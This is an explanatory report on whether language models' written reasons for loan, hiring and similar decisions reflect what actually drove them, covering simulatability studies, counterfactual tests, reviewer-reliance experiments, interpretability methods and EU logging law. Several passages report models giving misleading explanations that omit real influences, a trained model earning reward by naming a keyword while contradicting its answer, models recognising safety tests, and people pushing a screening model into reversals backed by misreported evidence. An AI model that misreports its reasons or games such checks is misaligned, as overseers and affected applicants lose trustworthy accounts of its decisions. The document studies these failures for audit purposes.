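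The reasons were also much fuller than the one in the loan case. The prompt asked for a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors, and in the tests with Qwen models the explanations averaged 135 words. A lender whose reason field holds a single phrase shouldn't expect the same gain.

For these Qwen models, the explanations helped predictors more than the reasoning traces did, although the traces averaged 722 words. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the useful parts are harder to find in a long trace. But in Young's study, models mentioned planted hints far more often in their traces than in their final answers, so a lender has reason to keep the traces as well as the explanations.

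A model's reasons may be more informative when it reports high confidence. With Claude Opus 4.5, the reasons raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points when the model reported high confidence, 8.9 at medium confidence and 2.9 at low. Gains were also larger at high confidence than at medium for the other commercial models. But stated confidence was a poor guide to whether the decision was right. Across all 18 models, high-confidence answers were correct 57% of the time, while low-confidence answers, which were much rarer, were correct 68% of the time.

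### Would any sensible reason do?

A predictor might benefit from any competent discussion of a case, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each reason with one that a model from a different family had given for the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with the model's own reasons | Gain with another model's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
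| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, predictors did better with a model's own reasons than with another model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one case from the employee dataset, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 gave her short time there as the strongest risk, while Sonnet pointed to low pay for someone of her age and education. A second, similar employee had a higher degree and had been with the company longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that this second employee would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's answer for her correctly when they read that model's own reason and wrongly when they read the other model's.

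Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The Gemma models write no reasoning trace, so their advantage can't come from rereading one. This is evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that a model has no access to the process behind its output. But the advantage may not require introspection. A model that tends to write about length of service will probably do so again in the next case, and those words may influence its answer.

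The table also shows that another model's reasons produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so only a small but real part of it depended on the particular model that made the decisions. Most of what the predictors learned could have come from a model that didn't know how the first one had decided. In the loan case, a sentence about debt would help a reader guess the next decision partly because most models, like most lenders, treat high debt as a reason to refuse.

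### Reasons that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call a reason highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading it. Between 5.8% and 15.1% of the reasons were highly misleading, and the figure for the leading commercial models was about 7%. The count doesn't exclude cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway, so the reasons may not have caused all of these errors.

In one Moral Machines case, a car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that keeping the car on its course is generally better than swerving into a crossing. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so it spared the women again. Claude Opus 4.5 also spared the women both times, giving a principle against actively causing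 harm in the first version and abandoning it in the second.

Each model answered each case only once, and the researchers chose this example from thousands, so chance could have played a part. Still, a reader who took the stated principle seriously would have predicted both models' answers incorrectly.

In another example, closer to lending, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000 and gave her occupation as the dominant factor. It predicted that a Black, divorced manager with otherwise identical details did not. The first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both details changed, the pair can't show which of them mattered. It also can't show whether the model would give the same answers on a second run.

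The average gain also varied widely between datasets. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for Moral Machines, where some models' reasons made the guesses worse (Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30.4%). In a smaller test on social stereotypes, two models had gains of 2.9% and 9.4%. These figures suggest that reasons are least informative when a decision depends on what kind of person it concerns, which is also when an applicant has the most cause to doubt them.

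Mayne and colleagues draw the milder conclusion from their income data that misleading reasons arise mostly because models are poor at explaining how they weigh relevant facts, not because of hidden social bias. Misleading reasons were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This explanation seems likely for most of the errors, but a fact that seldom changes a decision can produce few misleading reasons. Biases of a few percentage points that the reasons don't mention, like those in hiring and loan decisions, would be hard to detect this way.

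### Predicting is weaker than naming a cause

A recorded reason can help a reader predict decisions well without being their cause. Suppose the lender's model marks down applicants from certain districts but cites their debt ratios as the reason. If most applicants with high ratios live in those districts, a reader who expects the model to refuse people with high ratios will usually be right.

Pairs of real cases preserve such connections. That keeps them realistic, but the lender can't use a high gain to separate the effect of the ratio from that of the address. To do that, they would need two files that differ only in the address.

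Conversely, a reason might name the true cause and still have a gain of zero because the predictor had already guessed it. The reason would be faithful, but that reader would learn nothing new from it.

The tasks were also simpler than reading a loan file. Except in Moral Machines, each case was a short description of 8 to 13 facts, with numbers grouped into ranges, and the model answered yes or no. A loan model reads payslips, letters and a credit report, then writes several scores. A lender could adapt the test by asking predictors whether a similar applicant's total would reach 65, or what that applicant would score for repayment capacity. A good result would support the reason field in general but not any single entry. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

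### The case against testing at all

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing tests of faithfulness are not suitable for reasons that language models write about their own outputs. Many of these tests remove or change words in the input and check whether the output changes as the reason would suggest. The paper gives three objections:

- **Randomness.** The same model can give different answers and different reasons for the same input, so a single run is poor evidence about either.
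- **Sensitivity to wording.** Removing a comma can change a model's answer. When a test changes the input and the answer changes too, the cause may be the new wording rather than the new facts.
- **Unreliable edits.** A model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still predict the sentiment of a review after researchers have deleted every word that expresses one. Edited text may also look unnatural enough to trigger a refusal, and text that another model wrote may contain patterns that the tested model responds to.

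These objections are strong against a test that deletes words and runs the model once, but weaker against the study by Mayne and colleagues. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite that study but do not discuss it in detail, and they leave simulatability out of their review because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness by having two models answer each of the similar cases many times. A predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would have reached a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness doesn't explain most of the shortfall from 100%.

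The wording of the prompt also had little effect in their tests. The gain for Qwen3-32B varied only from 26.3% to 29.9% across three versions of the instructions. These versions changed the role that the prompt assigned to the model, for example from "physician" to "cardiologist", and did not test the effect of stray commas. Unreliable edits are less of a concern in the main test, because it deletes nothing and six of its seven datasets use cases from existing data.

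Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that asking a model for a reason may change its decision. That complicates research on how models decide when they aren't asked for one. It hardly matters for a lender, because the system always requests a reason, and the applicant wants to know about the decision made with that request.

The concern about what a model learned in training is harder to answer. A loan model might assess an applicant using generalizations from its training about similar borrowers and rely little on her documents. Its recorded reasons could still predict its decisions well, because it would apply the same generalizations to the next applicant.

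Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a reason as an argument to evaluate rather than as a report on the model. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. They call a reason actionable if it helps people make better decisions. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful reason, so their proposal still needs a test of faithfulness. The proposal also assumes that people evaluate such arguments critically.

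### What reviewers do with a written reason

Experiments on human reviewers give mixed support to that assumption. In the experiment closest to the loan case, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten loan applications, each described by eleven facts. Participants first decided alone. They then saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and they could change their answer.

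One group saw only the advice, while the other four could also explore explanations. These came from standard methods for analysing a prediction model, such as ranking the facts that most affected the result. One of these groups used a dashboard and two used a scripted chat, one version of which referred to the facts the participant had relied on. The last group could question an agent based on GPT-4, which ran the same methods and described the results in words.

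| Support | Agreed with the advice | Kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat with the user's own criteria | 85% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 agent | 89% | 11% | 63% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People with explanations followed the advice more often, which corrected some of their mistakes but also made them abandon correct answers. When the advice was wrong, people who saw only the advice gave up a correct answer in 43% of cases on average, compared with 89% for people who used the GPT-4 agent. The difference between these two groups was large and significant, although each person had few chances to reject wrong advice because only about three of the ten recommendations were wrong.

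Participants with the GPT-4 agent took an average of 62 minutes, compared with 22 for those who saw only the advice, so haste doesn't explain the result. The GPT-4 group also had a poorer idea of which facts mattered to the system than the other groups that received explanations. He et al. suspect that explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, and that fluent text strengthened it.

The GPT-4 agent was tested in a follow-up outside the study's preregistered plan. Participants could question the agent, which a loan officer can't do with a reason field. Its answers also drew on an actual analysis of the prediction model, so they had a better basis than most stored reasons, but people still accepted wrong advice more often.

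*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with fixed written reasons. In the study, 320 people judged either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Each person judged 20 cases with the help of predictions from GPT-4o, which were right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw a reason that GPT-4o had written after its prediction, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

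The reasons did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral reason than with none, but the extremely persuasive style seemed to add little. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Participants learned after every case whether they had been correct. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether an approved borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused one would have, so she has less chance to notice that a convincing reason misled her.

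Written reasons can help when the reader can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam.

The study found that people got 48.5% of the questions right when they saw only the model's answer and 72.5% when they also saw its reasoning. The model alone got 60% right. With the reasoning, people accepted 89.2% of the model's correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, more than with any other kind of support.

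A loan file, unlike an exam question, doesn't contain everything a reader needs to find a flaw in the argument. An officer can check whether the documents support the 43% figure, but she can't tell from them whether that ratio should have lowered the applicant's score by 18 points, or whether the applicant would have repaid.

In the best-known recent hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of them biased. The candidates for each of 16 jobs were equally qualified men of different races, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. HR Dive reports that their choices matched the recommendations when the bias was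 moderate and were only slightly less biased than the recommendations when it was severe. According to *BiasLab* (2026), up to 90% chose the favoured candidates.

These results show that a human check may give little protection, but they don't isolate the effect of a written reason. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who see a prediction with a reason linked to evidence. It also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of candidates than for others. The review cites a study of 15 service firms in which managers who overruled a hiring test more often tended to make worse hires, so more disagreement isn't always better.

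The findings on predictors and on people are compatible because they concern different uses of a reason. An auditor can read hundreds of reasons from one system, predict its decisions on similar cases and count her wrong predictions. A loan officer reads one reason about one applicant and must decide whether the recommendation is right. The same reason could help the auditor understand the model and make the officer too willing to accept its recommendation.

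A lender can measure this effect in its own staff. It could have officers judge a sample of files before and after seeing the recommendation, log both judgments, and show the stated reason in only half of the cases. Deciding first won't necessarily protect officers from bad advice, since participants in the loan experiment decided first and still gave up correct answers. But the lender could use the log to count how often officers changed their minds, and check the files later to see how often they were right to.

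The screen could also show how uncertain the score is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which information about uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice and rely on it less. In the loan case, the officer might see that ten runs gave totals from 57 to 67 (again invented figures). She would know that the model had sometimes scored the same file above the threshold, which she couldn't learn from a sentence about the debt ratio.

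## Testing whether a recorded reason names a cause

A lender can test the reason "Debt-to-income ratio of 43%" by lowering the ratio in the applicant's file and running the case again. A single approval after the edit would be weak evidence that the ratio caused the denial, because about 16% of runs in the invented loan case approve even the original application.

### A test for one decision

The lender can compare approval rates over many runs, using counterfactuals of the application:

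1. It takes the finished prompt from the event log and uses the same model version and settings.
2. It makes a copy that changes the fact in the stated reason, here the debt ratio.
3. It makes another copy that changes a fact the reason leaves out, such as the address, or adds a personal detail that shouldn't matter.
4. It runs the original and both copies many times. It alternates between them, so that an unannounced update to the model doesn't affect only one version.
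5. It compares the share of runs that end in approval.

Suppose one copy of the application has a ratio of 30%, the other has the applicant mention her religion, and the lender runs each version 50 times. The figures are invented.

| Version | Approvals in 50 runs | Rate | Difference from original | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 16% | | |
| Debt ratio of 30% | 41 | 82% | +66 points | +51 to +81 |
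| Religion mentioned | 10 | 20% | +4 points | −11 to +19 |

With approval rates p₁ and p₂ and n runs per version, the interval is:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The result for the debt ratio supports the stated reason. Lowering the ratio raised the approval rate by far more than random variation could explain, so an applicant who pays down her debts has a good chance of a different decision from this model. The test doesn't show that the ratio was the only influence.

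The result for religion doesn't show whether it had an effect, because the interval includes both a fall of 11 points and a rise of 19. A lender could truthfully report "no significant difference", but a reader could easily take that to mean religion made no difference.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level (statisticians call this 80% power), the lender needs roughly this many runs of each version:

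n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a rise from 16% to 20%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2944 / 0.0016, or about 1,440 runs. With 50 runs, the test can reliably detect only a rise of about 24 points or more.

Comparing the average totals would take fewer runs than comparing approvals, because a total of 64 carries more information than "declined". If the totals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, a rise from 16% to 20% corresponds to less than half a point in the average total. The lender could detect that difference with about 670 runs of each version.

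### Why small biases need many cases

At the prices that Rao and Callison-Burch report, 2,880 runs would cost between about $43 and $127. That is little for a disputed mortgage, so money is not the main obstacle. But those runs would test only one detail, in one wording, in one file. Testing many details would also require the Bonferroni correction, which means more runs of each version.

An audit of many cases is better suited to detecting small biases. Arcuschin and colleagues used 2,500 pairs of applications to establish the 3.7-point effect of religion. Using many different files also makes the result less likely to depend on an oddity in one of them.

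However, the average effect in such an audit reveals little about any one person, because a small shift in scores matters most near the threshold. Suppose mentioning a religion adds half a point to every total. This raises the chance of approval by about 6 or 7 percentage points for a file that averages 65, but barely changes it for a file that averages 50. An audit can therefore establish that the lender's model treats a group differently, but not whether this applicant was refused a loan as a result.

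### Edits that change too much

Changing the debt-to-income ratio from "43%" to "30%" in one line leaves payslips and loan statements that still give a ratio of 43%. The model might give the file a lower score because of the contradiction, or calculate the ratio from the statements and ignore the edit. The lender also has to change the debts in the file, for example by removing a loan, but that changes the number of open accounts and could affect the credit history score.

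To deal with this, the lender could bring the ratio to 30% in several ways, such as smaller repayments in one copy and a higher income in another. If approvals rise by a similar amount each time, the ratio is probably responsible. An added sentence also needs a control. The lender could add a neutral sentence of the same length and see whether the approval rate changes as much.

Automated edits can produce odd combinations of facts. Arcuschin and colleagues illustrate the effect of religion with an applicant named Miguel Garcia who has a Hindu affiliation, a combination they acknowledge is unlikely. A model might respond to the odd combination rather than to the religion.

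Facts can also interact. Suppose the model refuses anyone with a ratio above 40% and also refuses anyone with an unexplained gap in employment. An applicant with both problems will still be refused if the lender corrects only one of them in a copy of her file, so changing one fact at a time would suggest that neither mattered. The lender therefore has to test combinations. Two facts require four versions of the file, but five require 32, or 1,600 runs at 50 runs per version.

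*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) gives a possible example of such an interaction from a hiring audit. The model GPT-OSS-120B gave a well-qualified software engineer a score of 85, whether the name on the résumé was Pooja Nadar or Pooja Duraisamy. When the researchers removed two required qualifications, Nadar scored 55 and Duraisamy scored 78. In India, the surname Nadar is associated with groups that the constitution protects against caste discrimination. The researchers picked out this pair after seeing the results, and other pairs differed in the opposite direction, so the gap may be due to chance. But a lender that tested the effect of names only on its strongest applicants could miss such an interaction.

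A lender could ask the model itself to suggest an edit that would reverse the decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested how often such edits change a model's prediction. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, which suggests that larger models may be better at this than the earlier finding by Mayne and colleagues implies. Whatever the model's size, the lender still has to run the edited file to confirm that the decision changes.

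### Comparing influence with mention

Tests on many cases can show how well a model's explanations separate the facts that affected its decisions from those that didn't. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the correlation between two variables, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Influence is whether changing a fact changes the decision. Mention is whether the explanation of the changed case includes that fact.

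Suppose an auditor makes 100 changes to loan files, with these invented results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the decision | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Did not change it | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

If a, b, c and d are the four counts, read row by row, the correlation is:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

φ = (12 × 60 − 8 × 20) / √(20 × 80 × 32 × 68) = 560 / 1,866 ≈ 0.30

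A value of 1 would mean that the model mentions exactly the facts that change its decision, and 0 would mean that a fact it mentions is just as likely to change the decision as one it leaves out. The value of 0.30 means that mentions give some information about which facts matter. Mentioned facts changed the decision in 12 of 32 cases (38%), compared with 8 of 68 (12%) for facts the model left out.

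An older test uses only the first row, where the model mentioned 12 of the 20 influential facts, or 60%. A model could score 100% on that test by copying the whole file into every explanation. This would not produce a positive correlation, because the model would mention non-influential facts just as often.

Siegel and colleagues applied the measure to 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into common-sense questions, making 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets. In one question, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the model has to judge whether the man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B first gave almost all of its probability to the answer that the text leaves this open. When the researchers added the word "greyish" before "building", the model gave a probability of 94% to the man being outdoors. Its explanation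 was that he was sweeping the ground, which was also true in the original question, and it didn't mention "greyish".

Larger models in the same family generally did better. But the correlation is hard to compare between datasets because it depends on how often the changes affect the model's answer. If only 20 of 2,000 changes affected the loan model's decision, and it still mentioned 60% of influential facts and 25% of the others, the correlation would fall from 0.30 to 0.08, even though its explanations would be no worse. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen's answer, and asking for shorter explanations appeared to make its explanations more faithful.

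Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a second measure. They ask each model for explanations of five different lengths and plot the share of influential facts mentioned against the share of non-influential facts mentioned. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about influence and 1 if they separate the two groups perfectly. A single point, with 60% of influential facts and 25% of non-influential facts mentioned, gives an area of 0.675, however rare influential facts are.

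An auditor who used either measure on the loan model would need to run each version several times. The researchers set the temperature to zero to avoid random changes. If the model approves a file in 16% of runs, two runs of the unchanged file disagree 27% of the time (2 × 0.16 × 0.84), so comparing single runs would make many facts that don't affect the decision look influential.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, points out that counting mentions by matching words misses synonyms and gives full credit to an illogical explanation that happens to contain the right word. The harmlessness of the test questions is a more serious problem. Training may have taught a model not to cite an applicant's religion, but it gives the model no such reason to leave out "greyish". Siegel and colleagues warn that tests on ordinary tasks could therefore overestimate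 how faithful a model's explanations are when it relies on something people would object to.

### Training a model on the test

If an auditor can score explanations this way, a developer can reward a model for scoring well. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two open 8-billion-parameter models. They used random words, as before, and hints towards a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

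For each question, researchers recorded whether the inserted text changed the model's answer. The model then wrote 16 explanations. Each received a reward of 1 if it mentioned text that had changed the answer or left out text that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would receive only half of the available reward.

The table gives the correlation between influence and mention before and after training. The first pair of columns covers new questions from the kinds of dataset used in training, and the second pair covers two other datasets.

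| Model and inserted text | Before | After | Other datasets, before | Other datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hints | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B, hints | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The gains were large on familiar datasets but carried over to other datasets only for hints, which follow a few fixed patterns that a model can learn to recognise. Training on one kind of insertion, hints or random words, did little to improve results on the other. The exception was Llama, which reached 0.18 on random words after training on hints. The paper's text describes this transfer as going from random words to hints, but its detailed results show almost none in that direction.

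In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this, but their explanations still tended to leave out the influences they could now detect. A lender therefore can't assume that a model able to identify an influence will include it in the reason field.

An explanation can also pass the test without naming a cause. One question was what Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would want to do next. Without an inserted word, Llama answered that he would give them in an organised fashion. When the researchers changed that option to "an tutorially organized fashion", it answered that he needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, its explanation was that Remy wouldn't worry about whether the directions were accurate or "organized in a tutorially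 fashion". This contradicts the answer and doesn't state that the strange word changed it, but it earned the full reward because it contains "tutorially".

Cheah and colleagues found no sign that the models were copying long stretches of the question to earn rewards. However, the explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence, which leaves a reviewer with less to check. The researchers recorded which insertions were influential before training but didn't check again afterward, so part of the gain could come from changes in the models' decisions rather than better disclosure. They also didn't measure how training affected accuracy.

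A lender that trained its loan model to disclose the effects of addresses and names might get reasons that are honest only about those two facts. If the same training also rewarded reasons that human readers liked, the model could learn to give faithful reasons except when readers would disapprove of them, as Siegel and colleagues warn. The lender would therefore have to test the model on facts that its training did not cover.

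### An audit of hiring systems

A test is easier to interpret when we know in advance how the decision should change. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) creates such cases by separating a candidate's job-relevant attributes from the irrelevant ones. The study starts with a résumé that meets exactly the required qualifications, then removes some of them or adds preferred ones. The candidate with strictly more relevant qualifications should win, and two candidates who differ only in irrelevant attributes should tie. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate in 96% of the unequal pairs.

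Roy and colleagues based their audit on this method. They wrote 15 versions of a résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, 210 in all, and had each of four open models assess every version 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations. Fifteen experts in the relevant fields compared edited résumés with the originals, and about 80% of their 186 judgments agreed with the intended order.

The table shows what happened when the researchers removed three required qualifications. The last column gives the estimated loss for one job, backend engineer, from removing only the evidence of database (SQL) experience.

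| Model | Jobs with fewer shortlistings (of 14) | Jobs with a lower average score (of 14) | Points lost without SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 13 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 14 | 3.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 14 | 19.6 |

A factor can change a model's scores without changing its yes-or-no decisions. For the backend job, removing three qualifications lowered MiniMax's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. This is another reason for the lender to compare totals as well as approvals.

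The last column also shows why the same stated reason can mean different things for different models. "No SQL experience" would name a major influence on GPT-OSS's score but a minor one on DeepSeek's, and only a test on the model in question can show how much the reason mattered.

The models' written assessments of individual qualifications were often wrong. When a résumé lacked a required qualification, DeepSeek detected this in 87% of cases and MiniMax in only 26%. A MiniMax record could therefore list a qualification as present when the résumé no longer contained evidence of it.

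Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of caste-associated surnames. In a parallel test with names common among ethnic groups in the United States, Nemotron's scores differed significantly in 29 comparisons between groups, while the other three models' scores showed no significant differences. Nemotron gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

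The second half of the audit examined whether people without the authority to change a decision could persuade the model to change it, and what happened to its reasons when they tried. The researchers compared 2,191 assessments with the model's ordinary assessment of the same résumé. The decision reversed in 93 cases, and the justification contained a new problem in all of them. For example, the model might report that the candidate met a requirement when the résumé didn't support that claim. New problems appeared in only 8 (0.4%) of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same.

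Roy and colleagues call this property fidelity, but they use the word for consistency that an outsider can observe. A justification passes if it agrees with the résumé, the screening rules and the permissions of whoever made the request. They say explicitly that the audit doesn't establish whether an explanation reflects the model's internal computation. The address version of the loan case would therefore pass this check.

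The score of 93 out of 93 is also less surprising because the rules allowed a shortlisting only if the candidate met every requirement, and the résumé's evidence hadn't changed. A reversed decision would nearly always rest on misreported evidence or contradict the reasons given for it, unless the ordinary decision was already wrong. The 0.4% counts only new problems, so it leaves out errors already in the ordinary assessments.

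This kind of check is still useful because it needs only the record and the résumé, and it can catch a decision that someone has improperly influenced. A lender could run it on every case and reserve the more demanding counterfactual tests for disputes and periodic audits.

### Looking inside the model

Counterfactual tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to its internal numbers can look for the steps between the prompt and the score. One method, the attribution graph, maps which internal features affect one another as the model produces a particular output. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, the graphs revealed hidden steps of reasoning and showed the model planning ahead in poems.

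The graphs also showed that one of the model's explanations was unfaithful. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation was plausible but described a different calculation, and checking the arithmetic could not have revealed the mismatch because the answer was right.

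A newer method looks for concepts that a model could put into words but doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ of the model, they calculate:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the model's list of numbers at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and h_final,t′ is the final list from which it produces its output at the same or a later position t′. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t would change h_final,t′. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts, so it reflects what a pattern of numbers generally leads the model to output. For a new prompt, the lens produces a ranked list of words at each position and layer.

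Some of these words appear nowhere in the text. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed these concepts inside the model, it sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it otherwise hadn't.

In the loan case, an engineer could look at the words that rank highly just before the model writes 55 for repayment capacity. If they included "poor" or "neighbourhood", she would have good reason to test the address. She could also suppress that concept and run the case many times to see whether the total rises. This would avoid unrealistic edits because the applicant's file would stay the same, but suppressing one concept might disturb others needed for the assessment.

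Not finding such a word would prove little. Gurnee and colleagues say the lens captures these concepts only approximately and incompletely. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a street address has several. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly unreadable. More importantly, their results suggest that models do most of their processing outside the part the lens can read. A slight preference for certain addresses could affect the score there without becoming something the model was ready to output.

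Many lenders also lack the access these methods require. The Jacobian lens needs the model's internal activations and the gradients connecting them to its output. Anyone who runs an open model can compute both, and the website Neuronpedia shows results for some open models. A lender that uses a commercial model over the internet gets only text and perhaps some token probabilities. It would have to ask the provider to examine the stored prompt, and it couldn't check the findings itself.

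## What the law requires to be recorded and explained

In the invented loan case, the law requires the lender to keep records of how its system operated, mainly so that supervisors can find faults. A separate legal duty requires it to give the applicant reasons for the refusal. The lender needs both logs and a refusal letter, because even good logs don't explain the decision to the applicant and a lawful letter may leave out most of what an auditor needs.

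### Duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by use, including hiring, education and assessing a person's creditworthiness, so the rules would normally cover the loan system.

Under the act's logging rule, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help with three things:

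- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- monitoring by the provider, the firm that developed the system, once it is on the market
- monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

All three concern the system as a whole rather than the decision to refuse one applicant. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when the system was used, which database was searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. For a credit system, the article requires only a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose.

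It is therefore unclear whether the lender has to log the finished prompt or the reason field. The act's concept of risk includes risks to fundamental rights, and a lender can't notice that its model marks down certain addresses if it logs only model versions, errors and average scores. This is a good argument for also logging individual inputs and scores, though the act doesn't explicitly require it.

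*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't meet Article 12 where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. On this reading, the lender would also have to record what the loan officer saw and did. That would improve the record, but the requirement is the paper's interpretation. Article 12 requires the names of human reviewers only for biometric systems.

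Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider's instructions to explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). A lender that builds its own scoring system on another company's model is probably both provider and deployer, but it does not control any reasoning trace that the model company withholds.

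Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. An applicant may well complain after a year, so a lender that deletes everything after six months would struggle to defend its decision. Data protection law may limit how long the lender can keep her personal data. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

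An older US rule, Regulation B, requires lenders to keep records of each credit application. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. For consumer credit, a lender must keep the application, any other recorded information used to evaluate it, and the stated reasons until 25 months after notifying the applicant. The regulation doesn't mention prompts or model outputs. The finished prompt and the four breakdown scores seem to count as information used in the evaluation, but a lender might argue that a reasoning trace does not.

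### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The EU logging duties do not bind the lender yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the first three sections of the act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26. These sections will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

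Some systems may stay exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was already in use before the relevant date, the act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. If the lender put its system into service in 2026, it could keep using the same design after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

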